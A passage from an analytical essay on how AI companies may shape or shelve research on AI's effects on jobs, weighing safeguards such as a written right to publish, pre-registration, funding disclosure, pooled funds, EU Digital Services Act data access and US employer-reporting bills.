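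A public list of completed studies would narrow the range even if it gave no results. If readers saw that the company had completed 100 studies, they would know that 40 were missing. The true favourable share would be 50 percent if all the missing studies were unfavourable and 90 percent if all were favourable. That range is still wide, but it rules out the last row of the table.

Fairly modest selection in what companies publish could produce a gap as large as the one in medicine. If half of all company trials were favourable, withholding about 43 percent of the unfavourable ones would produce a ratio of 1.27. Nobody can do this calculation for OpenAI, because the allegations that it held back unwelcome research don't include how many studies it completed.

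### How well the comparison fits AI companies

Researchers' daily work at AI companies is more like that at central banks than in medicine. Central bank economists study their own employer's decisions, and the same managers may influence their topics, drafts and promotions. Beliefs may also play a similar part at AI companies, since people who expect AI to do great good or great harm are probably more likely than others to join one.

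The financial motive to shift findings is stronger at AI companies than at central banks. A central bank has no product to sell, and its economists have no equity stake in policies such as quantitative easing. It is also a public body that a parliament can question. For these reasons alone, one might expect AI companies to shift findings more than central banks do.

But it is harder to say which findings an AI company wants. The Bank of England would prefer to learn that its policy worked, whereas almost any finding about AI and jobs helps a developer with some audience. If a developer's managers suppressed alarming results at some times and reassuring ones at others, a count like Cochrane's might show no gap, even though readers had missed a lot of good research.

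Drug trials have protections that research on AI and jobs lacks. Companies normally have to enter their trials in public registries, and they must give regulators evidence before they can sell a drug. An AI developer can start an economic study, dislike the result and drop it without any outsider knowing it existed. Sponsorship still measurably affects findings in medicine despite these protections, although many of the trials in the Cochrane review are probably older than the current rules. But a failed trial can keep a drug off the market, while a pessimistic paper about jobs is unlikely to stop a company from selling its model, so AI developers have less to gain from hiding any single result.

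Counts of this kind also need a comparison group of independent studies. Academics can estimate the effects of QE from published statistics, and governments and charities pay for their own drug trials. For questions that depend on AI developers' usage data, there will be no independent studies to count unless the developers give outsiders access to the data.

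## Which safeguards protected research

The answers to the six questions about independence show where companies and donors had control in each case. Google has two rows because it paid for research both in-house and at a think tank.

| Case | Who chose topics | Who held the data | Who did the analysis | Who approved release | Who worded the summary | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage at OpenAI | Mostly his team | OpenAI and public sources | His team | OpenAI | His team, after company review | OpenAI |
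| OpenAI's economists | The team and its managers, reportedly including the head of lobbying | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI staff | Not disclosed | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Institute | The institute, with Anthropic's trust | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic staff | Not disclosed | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google's researchers | The researchers, after consulting lawyers on sensitive subjects | Google and published work | Google staff, some with outsiders | Google's managers | The authors, sometimes at reviewers' request | Google |
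| Open Markets at New America | Lynn's group | Mostly public sources | Lynn's group | Disputed between Lynn and his chief executive | Lynn's group | Google and the Schmidts, among many donors |
| 2020 election study | The academics and Meta | Meta | Meta staff, following registered plans | The academics | The academics and Meta, separately | Universities, with Meta covering research costs |
| Think tanks such as Brookings and METR | Their staff, within what funders will support | Public sources and, for METR, developers | Their staff | Their staff, though developers can withhold private evidence | Their staff | Foundations, individuals and sometimes developers |

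No one has shown that a company invented a number in any of these cases. Companies and donors influenced the research before and after the analysis, by affecting which topics went ahead, whether a paper came out and how the public heard about it. Much of what outsiders know about this influence comes from leaks or former staff.

The cases differ most in what evidence researchers could still use after leaving. Barry Lynn and Miles Brundage continued their work elsewhere using public evidence, whereas an economist who leaves OpenAI loses access to the ChatGPT records. Of the researchers in the table, only the academics on the election study had a written promise that the company would not restrict their findings.

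### A reporting line away from lobbyists

When a research team reports to a chief scientist, its manager has less reason to fear an awkward paper, because the manager's job doesn't depend on passing or defeating a bill. Anthropic's separation of its institute from its policy team is the main test of this safeguard. The institute's researchers have published findings unfavorable to Claude, while OpenAI, whose chief economist reportedly answered to the head of lobbying, has faced complaints about shelved research. But comparing two companies can't show that the reporting line made the difference, since they also have different leaders and differ in how much they gain from looking candid.

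Google's case suggests that this safeguard may not offer much protection. The managers who wanted Timnit Gebru's paper withdrawn ran research, not lobbying. Central bank economists generally work under heads of research too, yet their papers report larger effects than academics' papers do.

Every reporting line in a company also ends with the chief executive. Saunders argues that regulators, investors and policymakers reward a company more for a tidy proposal than for an ambiguous finding. The chief executive feels all of that pressure, even if a chief scientist feels little of it.

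### A written right to publish

A written right to publish lists the only grounds on which a company may object to a paper, such as users' privacy or factual errors. The company has to name a specific problem and can't just say that the paper isn't ready. Once the researchers have dealt with any such problems, they can release the paper.

The election study and Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers both tested such a right, and there is no sign that Meta or Anthropic broke its promise. The Meta agreement did not settle what data the academics could ask for or how Meta would describe the results. Apollo Research addressed a different gap by getting OpenAI to agree that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its own work.

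All these rights belong to outsiders. Dean Ball has such a right for his own newsletter and book, but no AI developer is known to have given one to its in-house economists. OpenAI has published some of the confidentiality and publication terms it gives outside testers, so it could presumably write similar terms for its own staff.

An employee would also need protection against dismissal, because a company that can't block a paper can still fire its author, as the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots" showed. The right should include a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which silence counts as consent, so that a company can't block a paper by never finishing its review.

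### Pre-registration

Pre-registration stops researchers from running many comparisons and reporting only the one that gave a significant result. Suppose an economist checks 20 occupations in which AI has had no effect, and counts a result as significant if it would arise by chance only 5 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the economist had named a single occupation in advance, the chance of a false finding would be 5 percent.

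Of the six cases, only the 2020 election study really tested this, and registration did not control the order in which its papers appeared.

Pre-registration works less well for usage data, because the records often exist before the study begins. An economist at an AI company could look through them, find a striking pattern and then register a study of it. The American Economic Association runs a registry for randomised experiments, and its journals require authors to use it. But authors can register after an experiment has finished, any time before they submit the paper.

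A developer could remove most of this doubt by registering questions about future months. It could also let an outsider log every analysis its economists run, which would show how many comparisons they made before the published one.

### Disclosure of funding

Economists tightened their disclosure rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics complained that some of them had written about financial regulation without mentioning their ties to financial firms. Under the policy it adopted in 2012, the American Economic Association requires authors in its journals to disclose:

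- who paid for the study
- any interested party that has given an author at least $10,000 in total over the past three years, including help in kind such as access to data
- posts as an officer, director or board member of relevant companies or advocacy groups
- the same interests of a partner or close relative
- whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before its release

An interested party has a financial, ideological or political stake in the subject, so an author would have to name a foundation that campaigns on AI as well as a company that sells it. The last item is probably the most useful for research on AI, because people in the survey by Barrios and colleagues trusted a paper about half as much when the data supplier could review the results.

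Epoch AI made no such disclosure about its benchmark. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI, so a rule to name every funder would have forced it to break either the rule or the contract. In such cases, the association's policy requires authors to state that a confidentiality agreement exists and to disclose as much as the agreement allows. If Epoch AI had followed the same principle, its mathematicians would have known from the start that they were working for somebody who wanted to stay anonymous.

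The policy has two large gaps. It doesn't cover jobs that authors hope to get, the conflict of interest that worries Stephen Casper. It also binds only people who publish in the association's journals, and a company's report on AI and jobs can reach Congress without being published in one. The association urges economists to make the same disclosures in newspaper articles and testimony, but it has little power to enforce this.

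### Pooled funding

In a pooled fund, several donors pay in and independent managers choose the projects, so no donor can punish a researcher by withdrawing a grant. If five developers contribute equally and one leaves, the fund loses a fifth of its budget.

None of the six cases includes a pool of this kind for economic research. AVERI comes closest, because no donor provides most of its money and six companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's $200 million research fund is far larger, but all the money comes from Anthropic.

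Pooling money from several companies reduces each one's leverage over research, but not the influence of their shared interests. Five developers might all dislike a study that recommends taxing computing power, and the fund's managers would know this. A compulsory levy would help more because companies couldn't stop paying, though a government that picked the managers might have its own preferences about the findings. Neither arrangement gives economists access to usage data.

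### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to share data with researchers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers ask the company directly for data that is already public, such as posts. They apply to a national regulator for internal data, and the regulator can order the company to provide it.

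To get internal data, a researcher has to:

- work for a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the request is necessary and proportionate
- study a systemic risk in the EU, or how well the company is reducing it
- publish the results free of charge

Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base, but the second regulator always decides. For most large platforms, that is the Irish regulator. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request". The company can ask for changes and propose mediation, which does not bind the regulator. A company that thinks the researcher should get no data may have to appeal in Ireland at that point, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide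 by the law firm Matheson.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which are more generous to researchers than most voluntary agreements. Researchers can ask for the results of a company's A/B tests, in which it shows different versions of a product to different users. Companies should also supply records of changes to their systems, which would have helped readers of the 2020 election study. Applicants must disclose pending funding applications as well as existing funding, so the rules cover some of the future income that the American Economic Association's policy misses.

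#### First results

The first applicants have found the process slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities sought TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the application because it failed five of the seven conditions.

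The team hadn't proved that its members worked at their universities, because the documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and still support the law. They had treated the application like a research grant application, when it was a legal procedure that needed help from university lawyers and security staff. A large university can provide that help more easily than a small nonprofit.

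Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Regulators had still approved no requests for internal data by September, according to a write-up of a talk on the law that month by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

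Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) gave a conflicting account that same month in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They wrote that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Weller is probably right. AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week, and Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the application for an approval.

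A year without a confirmed approval is a poor start, but it doesn't mean the law will fail. The Commission has already fined X for breaching the separate duty to provide public data, so companies have some reason to take later orders seriously.

#### Whether it covers AI chatbots

The law has no category for chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. Another chatbot would come under Article 40 only if the Commission designated it too.

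Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and it is unclear how far the designation covers them. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if regulators agree, records of businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own software may be inaccessible.

The bigger obstacle for economists is that the systemic risks in the law include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children, but not unemployment or wages. Of the five subjects that OpenAI reportedly shelved, career advice may fit the list best, because advice that steered women away from well-paid work could count as discrimination. Long-run economic forecasting does not obviously fit any of the listed risks.

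### US proposals for employers to report AI's effects on jobs

In the United States, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley want data from employers instead of AI developers. They announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Major companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department, which would publish a summary. Foley's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) lists what they would have to count each quarter:

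- employees they laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- employees they hired because of AI
- vacancies they left open for reasons substantially related to AI
- employees they retrained because of AI

Employers would have 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to CIO Dive. The bill was one of six on AI and the labour market that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. All six were still proposals then, and there is no sign that Congress has since passed this one. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Warner also backs the milder, voluntary Workforce Transparency Act.

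The employers' reports would add information that usage data lacks, but they would still miss Pamela Mishkin's outsourced worker, who isn't on the American shop's payroll. The count of vacancies may be the most valuable figure, because slower hiring explains most of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers. It is also the easiest to get wrong, since a manager who decides not to create a junior post may leave no record.

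GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A firm may hire fewer juniors because of AI, high interest rates and weak sales together, so no single figure for AI's share is correct. Some managers will blame AI because it sounds better than falling sales, while others will avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. It would be safer to ask employers for facts, such as when they started using an AI product and how many people they employ in each age group. Economists could then compare these employers with similar firms and estimate the effect of AI.

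### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reason to worry about users' privacy, but the European rules allow a regulator to keep the data inside a secure system, where researchers can analyse it without taking copies. Many economic questions can also be answered with totals alone. For instance, AlgorithmWatch asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search, which doesn't require anyone's search history.

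Weller pointed out that the platforms argued researchers couldn't be trusted with such sensitive data, even though they regularly sell data to paying customers. These sales don't reduce the danger to users, but they suggest that privacy is not the companies' only concern.

Strict privacy rules make research harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that contracts will stop researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside the team, including journal reviewers. Readers would then have to trust the academics much as they now have to trust the company. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting a reviewer repeat the analysis in the same secure system.

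Trade secrets are harder to handle in economics, where the confidential number may be the finding itself. Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions on access but do not automatically justify refusing a request. Releasing data after a delay would also help. A developer's sales forecast from three years ago usually has little value to competitors, unlike its forecast for next year, and an economist checking the accuracy of the company's forecasts needs the old ones.

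### Whether companies would stop doing research

A duty to publish could lead companies to do less research. Suppose a company thinks a study is equally likely to produce a favourable result, worth $3 million to it, or an unfavourable one, which would cost it $5 million. If the company can hide an unfavourable result, the study is worth $1.5 million on average, before the cost of doing it. If the company has to publish either way, it loses $1 million on average and has no commercial reason to start.

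Public criticism already has a similar effect. OpenAI was criticized because some of the economists it had hired objected when it restricted their work. A developer that had never hired economists would have had no shelved projects to leak, so it would probably have faced less criticism even though it would have told the public less. Saunders quotes Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, as saying that companies will predictably cut corners unless somebody changes their incentives.

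The public would lose less than the number of cancelled studies suggests. In the example, readers would have seen the study only if it favoured the company, so it would have been poor evidence. The company would lose more, because its managers might have used a bad result to fix the product. Companies also need some research to run their business and would probably continue it under another name, such as product analysis, to avoid the duty.

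Drug companies can't avoid disclosure rules by giving up trials, because regulators require trials before approving a drug. AI developers aren't required to do economic research, so they could avoid a duty to publish by doing none. That duty would work better alongside rules that apply whether or not a company has studied the question. A public register of study titles, without results, would discourage research less than forced publication, but companies could still easily avoid it by studying nothing.

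The Digital Services Act partly prevents companies from avoiding scrutiny by not doing research. From January, OpenAI will have to assess the risks the law lists and pay for independent audits. Article 40 also covers records that a company holds but has never analysed, so a developer with no researchers could receive the same request for data as one with 50. Neither duty clearly covers effects on jobs and wages.
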